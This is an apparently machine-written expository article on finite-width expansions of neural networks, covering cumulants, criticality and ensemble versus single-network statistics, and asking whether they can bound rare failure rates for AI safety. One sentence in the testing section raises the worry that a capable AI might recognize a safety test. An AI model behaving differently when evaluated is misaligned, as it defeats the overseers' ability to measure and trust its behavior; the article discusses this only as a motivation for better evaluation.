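# Finite-width expansions of neural networks and whether they can guarantee network behavior

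## Wide networks, near-Gaussian activations and what counts as a guarantee

A finite-width expansion calculates the statistics of the signals inside a neural network without running the network. It starts from an idealized network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, where the signals follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and then adds corrections in powers of one over the actual number of neurons per layer. Theorists developed the method mainly to understand how networks train. More recently, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center took up closely related calculations for safety purposes in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They want to estimate how often a network does something rare and dangerous, including things too rare to turn up in testing.

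### The network and its random start

A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the result. The value before σ is applied is the neuron's preactivation, and the value after is its activation. In symbols, neuron i with inputs sⱼ has preactivation zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ and activation σ(zᵢ). A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

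A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has its neurons arranged in layers, with every neuron in one layer feeding every neuron in the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers. (Some authors also count the output layer, which makes their L larger by one.) Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain MLPs along with other components, but most of the theory concerns plain MLPs. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which is based on joint research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) say they chose MLPs for teaching purposes and saw no technical obstacle to treating other architectures.

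Training adjusts the weights in small steps from a random starting point, called the initialization. If every weight started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, and the layer would behave as if it had one neuron. So practitioners draw each weight independently, typically from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C/n, where C is a constant such as 2. Dividing by n keeps a preactivation, which is a sum of n random terms, from growing with the width.

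### Why a wide layer is nearly Gaussian

For a fixed input and random weights, a preactivation in the first hidden layer is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is Gaussian at any width. After the nonlinear function it is no longer Gaussian. A ReLU, for example, outputs exactly zero with probability one half. A neuron in the next layer sums n of these non-Gaussian outputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. The terms are independent and of similar size, so by the central limit theorem their sum is close to Gaussian when n is large. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) summarizes the case with one hidden layer, where the preactivations are Gaussian at every width but the output becomes Gaussian only as the width goes to infinity.

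Deeper layers are harder to analyze because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same neurons below them. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, handles this by first holding the activations of one layer fixed. The neurons in the layer above are then independent, because each has its own weights, and each is close to Gaussian. Their common variance depends on the average squared activation in the fixed layer. When that layer is allowed to vary again, the average changes from one draw of the weights to the next. But it is an average over n neurons that are only weakly correlated, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as n grows. The neurons above then no longer share a source of randomness, and they become independent Gaussians. At any finite width the variance still varies a little, and if the weights are Gaussian,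 this is the only reason the neurons are not exactly Gaussian.

Radford Neal obtained the infinite-width limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s. His thesis treats two output neurons as independent because the weights into them are independent but, as Hanin points out in a footnote, the neurons are independent only at infinite width. Hanin's theorem covers any fixed depth, practically every nonlinear function in use, and weights that need not be Gaussian. Matthews and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that finite networks in the literature "may be very close" to the limit.

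Theorists use cumulants to measure how close a distribution is to Gaussian. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance (for a single variable, the variance). Each higher cumulant measures a kind of correlation that the lower ones do not account for, and for a Gaussian every cumulant above the second is zero. For a variable z whose distribution is symmetric around zero, the fourth cumulant is E(z⁴) − 3E(z²)², where E is the average.

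Suppose a coin toss z is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both z² and z⁴ always equal 1, so the fourth cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2, whereas a Gaussian's is 0. The sum of n independent tosses, divided by √n, still has variance 1. Cumulants of independent variables add, so the sum has fourth cumulant −2n, and dividing the sum by √n divides that cumulant by n². The result is −2/n, which is −1 for two tosses and about −0.008 for 256. Preactivations in a wide random network follow the same pattern, with n now the width. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, showed that their fourth cumulant shrinks in proportion to 1/n and that the higher ones shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

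This ordering makes an expansion possible. An expansion in 1/n, where n is the width, writes a quantity, such as the distribution of a network's outputs, as its value at infinite width plus a correction divided by n, another divided by n², and so on. The theorist works out the first correction or two, layer by layer, and drops the rest. Yaida proposed treating finite-width networks this way, and Hanin credits that paper as the first systematic method for arbitrary depth, width and nonlinear function. Earlier corrections covered only special quantities in linear and ReLU networks. Roberts and Yaida built the method into what physicists call an effective theory, which keeps the few statistics that matter at large width and neglects the others. They stop at the 1/n term and expect good accuracy when the depth-to-width ratio L/n is small, as they think it is for most networks in practical use.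 They also meant the theory to cover trained networks, not just those with random weights. According to Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), which announced the book, the theory makes it possible to write down explicitly the function that a fully trained network computes.

### Four things that people call a guarantee

For safety purposes, a guarantee is a claim about a network's behavior with a stated and justified bound on its error. Researchers use the word, or similar ones, for four different things, not all of which meet this definition.

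The strictest kind of guarantee is a proof about one given network. A verification tool takes a network, an input condition and an output condition, and tries to prove that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task. Given a classifier of handwritten digits, an image and a small distance ε, the tool must either prove that no change to the image within ε alters the classification or find a change that does. A correct answer either way earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The winning tool propagates upper and lower bounds through the network and splits the problem into cases to tighten them.

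A single bad input in the region makes the claim false, regardless of the network's average behavior. But a proof covers only the region in its specification, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run in rounded arithmetic. Rounding can create or destroy counterexamples, so the organizers had to revise their rules this year.

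A theorem about infinite width is also proven, but it describes the limit of a sequence of ever wider networks. Hanin's theorem establishes that this limit is Gaussian, but it doesn't bound the discrepancy at width 256. Other theorems supply a rate. Wu and colleagues prove that, at fixed depth and with polynomial nonlinearities, they can make the mean squared error of their estimates fall as any chosen power of 1/n, using correspondingly more computation. They expect the result to extend to the ReLU, which is not a polynomial. A rate is more informative than a limit alone, but it leaves the constant unspecified. An error "of order 1/n" might be 0.1/n or 1,000/n, which at width 256 is 0.0004 or almost 4.

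We can also trust an estimate because the method behind it has been accurate on similar networks. Wu and colleagues ran their method on random ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer, compared the results with reference values from about 17 billion random inputs, and reported the average error over five draws of the weights. Anyone who draws another network in the same way has good reason to expect an error of about that size. That reason doesn't apply to other kinds of networks, and Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random networks, not for partly trained ones. Roberts and Yaida also checked their formulas numerically, but they left the plots out of their book because a reader learns little from two overlapping curves. That is reasonable in a textbook, but it means the book doesn't give an error bar that someone could use in a safety case.

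Finally, testing gives a statistical bound that needs no theory of the network. Suppose a network runs on N independent inputs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out every p that makes this probability smaller than 5%, which leaves failure rates up to p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

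Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, has a harm rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. For common failures that is a respectable result. Kaur's figures for rarer ones are less comfortable:

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run of 520 trials anyway |
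|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A network that fails on one in ten million requests will fail about a hundred times in a billion requests, and ruling out that rate in advance would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

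The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families written from one template. With 25 prompts to a family and a mild correlation of 0.1 within each, the usual correction reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one. The inputs also have to resemble those the network will meet in use. If a failure occurs only in situations that the test leaves out, a test with no failures places no limit on how often it will occur in use, however large N is. A capable system might even recognize the test. The organizers of AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a public contest held in 2026, give this worry as a reason for working from a network's weights instead.

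More targeted testing helps. Kaur calculates that if an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive prompts when the harm rate in question is one in a thousand. But the tester must first know both percentages, and measuring the 90% requires a model already known to be unsafe in the relevant way.

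### The argument in six premises

Finite-width expansions look attractive because of this gap. A calculation from the weights does not depend on observing a failure, so it might estimate a failure rate of one in a billion with about as much work as a rate of one in a hundred. Like a verifier's proof, the result would apply to one given network, but it would bound how often failures happen and would not have to exclude every bad input. Wu and colleagues hope for something like this but do not claim to have it. The argument needs six premises.

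1. The expansion predicts activation statistics at initialization. For a network with random weights, the infinite-width value plus a few corrections comes close to the true means, covariances and higher cumulants.

2. The prediction concerns the network in hand. The Gaussian limit describes an ensemble average, taken over random draws of the weights with the input fixed. A safety claim needs a single-network average, taken over random inputs with the weights fixed.

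3. The error has a known bound at the actual width and depth. For a network with 256 neurons per layer and 8 hidden layers, that means a number, with a reason to believe it.

4. The bound is tight enough for rare events. An uncertainty of 0.001 hardly matters to a probability of 0.2, and it swamps a probability of one in a million.

5. All this survives training. Training selects the weights for a purpose, and afterwards they are no longer independent random draws.

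6. The predicted quantity bears on safety. An average activation, or the chance that some output crosses a threshold, has to correspond to a harm that people care about, on the inputs that the network will really receive.

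## How corrections in powers of 1/width are calculated

The first of the six premises, that the expansion predicts activation statistics at initialization, is the easiest to examine. Deriving the leading correction takes only a few lines of algebra, and anyone can check the result by sampling random networks.

### A Gaussian whose variance is random

Fix an input, draw the weights at random, and pick a neuron in any layer after the first. Its preactivation is z = b + Σⱼ Wⱼσⱼ, where σ₁, …, σₙ are the activations of the n neurons below it, the bias b has variance B and each weight Wⱼ has variance C/n. As in Hanin's argument for the infinite-width limit, we first hold those activations fixed. Then z is exactly Gaussian, whatever the width, with mean zero and variance

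S = B + (C/n) Σⱼ σⱼ².

Since S differs from one draw of the network to the next, z follows a mixture of Gaussians over all draws, some narrower than average and some wider. Such a mixture has a higher peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance, and the fourth cumulant measures the difference. For a Gaussian with variance S, the average of z⁴ is 3S². Averaging over S as well gives E(z⁴) = 3E(S²) and E(z²) = E(S), so

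E(z⁴) − 3E(z²)² = 3E(S²) − 3E(S)² = 3 Var(S).

The fourth cumulant is three times the variance of S, which is itself a variance. Because S contains an average over n neurons, Var(S) and the cumulant are both of order 1/n. Roberts and Yaida, who call S the stochastic metric, begin their account of non-Gaussian behavior with this calculation.

A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons gives a definite number. Leave out the biases and set C = 2, so that each weight into the output has variance 2/n. The hidden preactivations are independent Gaussians with some variance K, which depends on the size of the input. A ReLU passes only the positive half of each, so the average of σ² is K/2 and the average of σ⁴ is half of 3K². The variance of a single σ² is then 3K²/2 − K²/4 = 5K²/4. Since S is 2/n times a sum of n such terms, its mean is K and its variance is

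Var(S) = (4/n²) × n × 5K²/4 = 5K²/n.

The fourth cumulant of the output is 15K²/n. Dividing it by the squared variance K² gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and 15/n here, or about 0.059 at width 256. This formula is exact when there is only one hidden layer. Although the excess kurtosis is small, the variance S fluctuates considerably more, with a standard deviation at width 256 of √(5/256), or about 14%, of its mean.

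All the neurons in a layer share the same S. Their preactivations are uncorrelated because each neuron has its own weights, but a draw that makes S large tends to make them all large in magnitude. If the example network has two outputs, the correlation between their squares is about 2.5/n, or roughly 1% at width 256.

The same reasoning corrects other statistics. Suppose we want the average of some function f(z). If S always equaled its mean, this would be an ordinary Gaussian average, written ⟨f⟩. A small increase in the variance of a Gaussian changes the average of f by half that increase times the average of the second derivative of f. Applying this rule twice, and noting that fluctuations of S around its mean cancel at first order, we get

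E f(z) ≈ ⟨f⟩ + (Var(S)/8) ⟨f⁽⁴⁾⟩,

where f⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative. Setting f = z⁴ gives back 3 Var(S). If the neuron is itself a ReLU in a second hidden layer, its mean activation comes out lower than the infinite-width value by a fraction 5/(8n), or 0.24% at width 256. The formula also gives the shape of the distribution. At width 256 the peak is 0.7% higher than a Gaussian's. There is slightly less probability between about 0.74 and 2.33 standard deviations from zero, and slightly more beyond that.

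The method describes a few neurons at a time. Yaida points out that the number of outputs has to stay fixed while the width n grows. If there are as many outputs as neurons in a hidden layer, the small correlations add up, and calculating the joint distribution would require summing an infinite series of terms.

### From one layer to the next

In deeper layers, the neurons in the layer below are no longer independent, so the calculation has to track their statistics from layer to layer. For a single input, two numbers per layer, the kernel K and the four-point vertex V, are enough to compute the fourth cumulant to order 1/n. K is the variance of a preactivation at infinite width. V equals n Var(S) to leading order, so the fourth cumulant is 3V/n. In the first layer, K = B + C|x|²/n₀, where |x|² is the squared length of the input and n₀ is the number of its components, and V = 0 because the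 preactivations are exactly Gaussian.

The kernel recursion gives the next layer's value, marked with a prime, from the present one:

K′ = B + C ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

where the brackets average over a Gaussian z with variance K. For two different inputs, the product of the two activations takes the place of the square, and the kernel becomes a covariance.

The recursion for V comes from the variance of S in the next layer. Since S contains a sum of σⱼ² over n neurons, its variance has n terms in which a neuron is paired with itself and n(n − 1) terms in which it is paired with a different neuron. The prefactor is C²/n². The self-pairings contribute at order 1/n simply by their number. The other pairings are about n times as numerous, but each is smaller by a factor of order 1/n, because two different neurons are related only through the random variance they share. So both groups matter equally, and the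 result is

V′ = C² (⟨σ(z)⁴⟩ − ⟨σ(z)²⟩²) + χ² V, with χ = dK′/dK.

The first term is the new non-Gaussianity that the present layer creates. The second is the non-Gaussianity of earlier layers multiplied by χ², where χ is the rate at which the next layer's kernel changes with the present layer's kernel. This version assumes that all hidden layers have the same width. If the widths differ, the second term is also multiplied by the ratio of the present layer's width to that of the layer below.

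Yaida's 2019 paper derives the vertex recursion for any four inputs and a third recursion for the 1/n correction to the kernel. Together with the kernel recursion, these two recursions determine the distribution of the preactivations to order 1/n. Every bracket in the recursions is a Gaussian integral over at most four variables, which a computer can evaluate for any reasonable nonlinear function.

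### Criticality

If a small change in the input changes the kernel in one layer, each further layer multiplies that change by the factor χ. For a ReLU network without biases, ⟨σ(z)²⟩ = K/2, so K′ = (C/2)K and χ = C/2. Over thirty layers, the kernel grows about 17-fold if C = 2.2, shrinks to about 4% of its starting value if C = 1.8, and stays constant if C = 2.

Criticality is the choice of C and B that avoids both kinds of exponential behavior. It requires the kernel recursion to have a fixed point (a value of K that it maps to itself) at which χ = 1 and a second factor, which governs the difference between two nearby inputs, also equals 1. For the ReLU, both factors are C/2, so C = 2 and B = 0 is critical. For the hyperbolic tangent, C = 1 and B = 0 is critical. Its fixed point is K = 0, and the kernel still falls toward it, but only as a power of depth. Some nonlinear functions have no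 critical setting, and Roberts and Yaida list the sigmoid and the softplus among them.

At criticality, the ratio of the vertex V to K² grows linearly with depth, where K is the kernel. For the hyperbolic tangent, V falls with depth, but K² falls faster. For the ReLU with C = 2, the kernel is constant and V grows linearly. The first term of the recursion is 4(3K²/2 − K²/4) = 5K², and χ² is 1, so every hidden layer adds 5K² to V. After L hidden layers, V is 5LK², and the excess kurtosis of the output is 15L/n to leading order. This is about 0.47 for eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 0.059 for one.

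When the hidden layers have different widths, Yaida's solution replaces L/n with the sum of 1/n over the hidden layers. A layer of 32 neurons contributes as much to this sum as eight layers of 256, so one narrow layer can make the approximation inaccurate for an otherwise wide network.

For the ReLU, criticality keeps the scale of the signal stable but does not reduce the relative size of the correction. If C is 2.2, each layer multiplies both K² and the inherited part of V by 1.21, so the excess kurtosis still rises by 15/n per layer. The linear law is only the leading term in 1/n, and it understates the growth once L/n is no longer small.

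### Hanin's hierarchy

Physicists first calculated the recursions above. Hanin (2024), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved them and extended the scheme to cumulants of every order. The proof covers MLPs with Gaussian weights and biases, a fixed depth, a fixed number of outputs, and hidden layers whose widths all grow in proportion to n. Every odd cumulant of the preactivations is exactly zero. An even cumulant of order k shrinks at least as fast as n^(1−k/2), which is 1/n for the fourth, 1/n² for the sixth and 1/n³ for the eighth. These powers are the best possible, as can already be seen in the second layer. Yaida had shown only that cumulants above the fourth shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

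The conditions on the nonlinear function are mild. For some r ≥ 1, its r-th derivative must exist almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. In addition, either the function must be smooth, or the infinite-width covariance matrix of the preactivations and their derivatives up to order r, taken over the inputs in question, must be strictly positive definite in every layer. The hyperbolic tangent is smooth and meets these conditions. The ReLU has a kink at zero, so it needs the covariance condition, which excludes some sets of inputs. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles every preactivation, so the preactivations of an input and its double are perfectly correlated and the covariance matrix is not strictly positive definite.

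The "hierarchy" in the title refers to how the recursions depend on one another. To leading order, the cumulants of order 2k in one layer depend only on cumulants of order 2k or lower in the layer below, so one can solve for the kernel first, then the fourth cumulant, then the sixth. Hanin proves this by studying averages over all the neurons in a layer, such as S. The hardest step is showing that fluctuations in these averages shrink with n as fast as they would if the neurons were independent. The general formula for E f(z) then has one term for each power of the fluctuation in S, and the approximation given earlier consists of its first two nonzero terms.

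We can follow the orders in the network with one hidden ReLU layer. For any mixture of Gaussians centered at zero, the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants of z are 3, 15 and 105 times the second, third and fourth cumulants of S. If we divide out those factors, as Hanin does, and set K = 1, the three cumulants are 5/n, 44/n² and 558/n³:

| Width n | Fourth cumulant ÷ 3 | Sixth cumulant ÷ 15 | Eighth cumulant ÷ 105 |
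|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| 256 | 0.020 | 0.00067 | 0.000033 |
| 1,024 | 0.0049 | 0.000042 | 0.0000005 |

The numerators grow about tenfold at each step, so the ratio of each cumulant to the one before is closer to 10/n than to 1/n. At width 256 this makes little difference. At width 32 the eighth cumulant in the table is still 40% of the sixth, so a calculation that stops early leaves out more than one would expect from the powers of n alone.

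Hanin's theorem gives the power of 1/width for each cumulant but not the values of the constants, which depend on the order of the cumulant, the inputs, the nonlinear function and the layer. For a single input, Hanin writes out the recursions for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants in full, but knows of no efficient way to compute the coefficients for general cumulants. Solving the three recursions for ReLU and hyperbolic tangent networks at criticality shows that these cumulants, relative to the kernel, grow as the first, second and third powers of L/n.

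### History and diagram methods

The expansion developed from work on the infinite-width limit. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) recounts that Neal's 1996 proof of the Gaussian limit covered networks with one hidden layer, bounded nonlinear functions, and weights with zero mean and finite variance. The paper also shows that with other weight distributions a wide network can converge to a non-Gaussian process, so an expansion around a Gaussian would start from the wrong limit. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended the analysis to deep networks and gave the kernel recursion. The first general results on finite width followed in autumn 2019. In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) bounded how fast a given correlation shrinks with the width n, including correlations that involve derivatives of the network, and confirmed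 a predicted 1/n decay numerically. Their method bounds the power of n but does not give its coefficient. Days later, Yaida's paper calculated the coefficients for preactivations with arbitrary nonlinear functions. Roberts and Yaida's 2021 book extended the calculation to gradients and training, and Hanin's proofs followed.

Feynman diagrams are a bookkeeping device from particle physics. Physicists draw one diagram for each way particles can interact, and fixed rules translate each diagram into a term of a formula. They suit neural networks because the mathematics is the same. A Gaussian theory describes particles that do not interact, and the 1/n corrections act as weak interactions. The direct algebra behind Yaida's recursions is long and gets much longer for higher cumulants.

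*Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the calculation for preactivations to one main rule. Preactivations in a layer come in pairs belonging to the same neuron, and each pair attaches to some neuron in the layer below, which contributes a factor 1/n. Summing over the choice of that neuron gives a factor n. The fourth cumulant has two pairs and hence two diagrams. The pairs attach either to the same neuron or to two different neurons connected by the lower layer's fourth cumulant. These diagrams give the two terms of the recursion for V. The sixth cumulant has three pairs, which can attach to one, two or three different neurons, and the calculation proceeds case by case in the same way.

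Banta and colleagues used this method to calculate the sixth and eighth cumulants for arbitrary inputs, whereas Hanin's explicit formulas cover a single input. Comparing the two revealed errors in an early preprint of Hanin's formulas, and the results agreed after these were corrected. Calculations this long are easy to get wrong, so a second method is useful as a check.

The diagrams also explain why tuning only two quantities, C and B, to criticality keeps every cumulant from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. Each cumulant could in principle depend on depth in its own way, but a disturbance in a cumulant of order 2k passes upward through k pairs of lines, and each pair contributes one factor of the same χ. Banta and colleagues show this at leading order for the two families of nonlinear functions that include the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent.

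In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) extended the rules to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which the theory of training needs. The NTK is the matrix that describes how a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. They prove that if the kernel is critical, so is every cumulant involving the NTK. They also prove that for the ReLU and similar functions, the average NTK of an input with itself has no finite-width correction at any order, so the correction appears only between different inputs.

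*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, August 2026) interprets finite-width corrections using Kenneth Wilson's renormalization theory, which studies how the description of a system changes with the scale at which one looks at it. The paper treats the infinite-width Gaussian as a fixed point in this theory. A finite-width correction is then relevant if it grows as the scale changes, irrelevant if it fades, and marginal if it persists. Howard and colleagues call the framework conceptual. They draw schematic flows without deriving the flow for any particular architecture, and they acknowledge that a network's inputs, unlike positions in space, often have no natural notion of scale. Their numerical illustration, an excess kurtosis that falls as 1/n with one hidden layer, follows from adding up independent terms. The paper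 gives someone who wants to predict activations a vocabulary and a list of quantities to measure, but no new corrections.

### Predictions against sampled networks

Yaida tested the first correction on one 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The networks had two hidden layers, of n and 2n neurons, and one output. For each n, Yaida drew the weights a million times and compared the histogram of outputs with the predicted distribution. The two agreed down to about n = 30 with ReLUs, and to about n = 10 in a linear network, where σ(z) = z.

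In both networks, the first correction kept working until the outputs departed substantially from a Gaussian, as their excess kurtosis at those limits shows. The ReLU formula gives 15(1/30 + 1/60) = 0.75 at n = 30. In the linear network, each layer contributes 6/n instead of 15/n, which gives 0.9 at n = 10. For the ReLU network, the excess kurtosis can also be calculated exactly, because S is a product of independent random factors, one for each hidden layer. The exact value at n = 30 is 0.79, about 5% above the first-order value. However, Yaida's comparison was visual, and a histogram of a million outputs contains little information about values that occur less than once in a million draws.

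Guillen and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using networks with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They solved the recursions for several inputs at once, which they believe nobody had done before. The calculation took between a few minutes and an hour on a laptop. They compared the fourth layer's kernel with an average over a million random networks, and its NTK with an average over 100,000, at widths up to 220. Above a width of about 20, the infinite-width value plus the first correction matched these averages closely, and better than the infinite-width value alone.

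On such a plot the large infinite-width term can hide an error in the small correction, so they also isolated the correction by subtracting the infinite-width value from the sampled average and multiplying the remainder by n. This should leave the 1/n coefficient plus smaller terms. The result approached the predicted coefficient as the width grew, although multiplying by n also magnified the sampling noise at large widths. The vertex V passed a similar test. These results are good evidence for the first premise in networks of a few layers, but only for averages over many draws of the weights.

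Their experiments on deeper networks support less of the theory. They followed the fourth cumulant through 30 layers of ReLU networks of width 300, drawing 10,000 networks and repeating this 1,000 times. The cumulant grew as a power of depth at C = 2, grew exponentially for larger C, and shrank exponentially for smaller C, as the theory of criticality predicts. But they fitted the power laws to the sampled values, so the experiment confirms the kind of growth but not its coefficient. For one input, the first-order formula gives an excess kurtosis of 15 × 29/300 = 1.45 in the thirtieth layer, while the exact value for a ReLU network is about 1.85.

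## The average over random networks and the behavior of one network

The recursions in the previous section give ensemble averages, which are taken over random networks. A safety claim requires a single-network average, taken over inputs with the weights fixed. Physicists call ensemble averages annealed and single-network averages quenched. The two can differ greatly even in a very wide network, so a method can satisfy the first premise, on activation statistics at initialization, and still fail the second, which requires a prediction about a particular network.

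### An output that averages to zero

One example is a single output of a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, no biases, and weights of variance 2/n in both layers. The input components are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

For any fixed input, this output averages to zero over random networks, because flipping the sign of every output weight gives an equally likely network with the opposite output. The variance is about 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4.

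Now fix the weights and let the input vary. The preactivation of hidden neuron j is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance |uⱼ|², where uⱼ is the list of weights into that neuron. This variance is close to 2. The ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves a mean activation of |uⱼ|/√(2π), or about 0.56. Since every hidden neuron has a positive mean, the output has the mean

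m = Σⱼ wⱼ |uⱼ|/√(2π),

where wⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to the output. For a given network m is a fixed number, and it is rarely close to zero. Over random draws of the weights its variance is n × (2/n) × 2/(2π) = 2/π, so its typical size is about 0.8. The width n cancels, and a wider network has just as large an offset.

The offset m, which differs between networks but not between inputs, therefore accounts for 0.64 of the total variance of 2. The remaining 1.36 is variation over inputs within one network, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.17.

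Suppose an output above 3 counts as a failure. Under the ensemble distribution, the failure rate is 1.7%. In a wide network with an offset of +0.8, the rate is about 3.0%, and with an offset of −0.8 it is about 0.06%. These two networks are equally likely under the ensemble distribution, yet the first fails about 50 times as often as the second.

The ensemble theory gives the typical size of the offset. Two random inputs with many components are nearly orthogonal, and the kernel recursion gives their outputs a covariance of 2/π, which is the variance of m. With four hidden layers, the covariance rises to about 1.36, and the offset then makes up two thirds of the total variance. But we have to look at a particular network's weights to learn whether its offset is +0.8 or −0.8.

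*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ensemble also leaves out a single network's sensitivity to the arrangement of pixels. At infinite width, the relation between the outputs for two images depends on the images only through sums of products of corresponding pixels. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these sums unchanged, so the ensemble theory gives the same results for the shuffled images. A given network would generally respond to them quite differently than to the originals.

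### When an ensemble result carries over

Some quantities hardly vary from one draw of the weights to the next, so their ensemble average is a good prediction for a single network. Physicists call such quantities self-averaging. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) defines a quantity as self-averaging, relative to a bound ε, if its variation between draws is small compared with ε. This variation often vanishes as the width of a random network grows, so *The edge of chaos* (2021) uses the ensemble average as an approximation that becomes exact at infinite width.

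In the example network, the variance of the output over inputs is self-averaging. Its average over draws is 1.36, and at width 256 a single draw typically differs from that by about 11%, a difference that shrinks as 1/√n. The mean of the output is not self-averaging at any width, and neither is the rate at which the output exceeds 3. But if we average that rate over all 256 outputs of one network, the offsets largely cancel and the result is again close to 1.7%. An average over many neurons can therefore approximate an average over many networks, but this doesn't help if only one of the outputs is dangerous.

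*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) finds a similar difference in a solvable model of training built from random matrices. In the limit of a large system, the training and test losses are the same for every draw of the matrices, but the model's output on a given input still depends on the draw.

Even without self-averaging, an ensemble result limits what a typical network can do. If the failure rate averaged over all draws is one in a million, then at most 1% of draws can have a failure rate above one in ten thousand, since otherwise the average would be higher. This argument (Markov's inequality) holds for any distribution of failure rates, but only if the network is a random draw from the ensemble. The bound that holds with 99% confidence is 100 times the average failure rate.

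*Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) uses "quenched" to describe variation within one network, rather than an average over inputs. It studies how strongly each output of a random ReLU network responds to small changes in each input component. An architecture has an annealed problem if this response, for a fixed pair of input component and output, varies too much between draws of the weights. It has a quenched problem if the responses of different pairs vary too much within one draw. Hanin proved that both problems occur under the same condition, a large sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. So in this case, an ensemble calculation describes what happens inside a typical network. But both definitions keep the input fixed, and the quenched one still averages its result over the weights, so neither gives the behavior of a particular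 network across inputs.

### Statistics over inputs

Wu and colleagues take the weights of a particular network and estimate its average output over random inputs. The statistics they need are the same in name as those of the effective theory, but many differ in size:

| Statistic of the preactivations, after the first layer | Over random weights, one input | Over random inputs, one network |
|---|---|---|
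| Mean of a neuron | 0 | order 1 |
| Variance of a neuron | order 1 | order 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 0 | order 1/√n |
| Third cumulants | 0 | order 1/n |
| Fourth cumulant of one neuron | order 1/n | order 1/n |
| Fourth cumulant of four different neurons | 0 | order 1/n^1.5 |

The zeros in the middle column come from the symmetry between positive and negative weights, which a single network does not have. Wu and colleagues prove that the sizes in the right-hand column are upper bounds for polynomial nonlinear functions and a fixed number of layers. The preactivations are close to Gaussian in both columns, but the Gaussian for a single network has a separate mean for each neuron and a separate covariance for each pair of neurons, about 33,000 pairs in a layer of 256. An algorithm has to compute all of these from the weights.

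Researchers had been doing this for means and variances since the 1990s. According to *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024), Frey and Hinton first gave formulas for the mean of a ReLU with a Gaussian input in 1999, and Gast and Roth later passed means and variances, but not covariances, through whole networks. They wanted to find out how uncertainty in an input affects the output.

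Fischer and colleagues replaced the distribution over weights with a distribution over data, and described how each layer of a given network converts the cumulants of its input into those of its output. Their framework allows cumulants of any order, but they tracked only means and covariances through the internal layers. They tested the method on a small classification task, using 50 random ReLU networks of each size. The predicted output distribution was close to the sampled one, and the error grew mildly with depth and shrank slightly with width.

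Wright and colleagues then derived an exact series for the covariance of two activations whose preactivations are jointly Gaussian. They tested it on random fully connected networks of width 100 with 4 and 8 layers, comparing the calculated means and variances with those sampled from 75,000 random inputs in each of 200 trials. On average, the means agreed to within 0.1%, and the sampled variances were 1% to 2% larger than calculated. Agreement this close on individual networks is good evidence that the approach works at moderate width. But the method has no way to reduce the remaining error, because it treats every preactivation as exactly Gaussian.

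### Cumulant propagation

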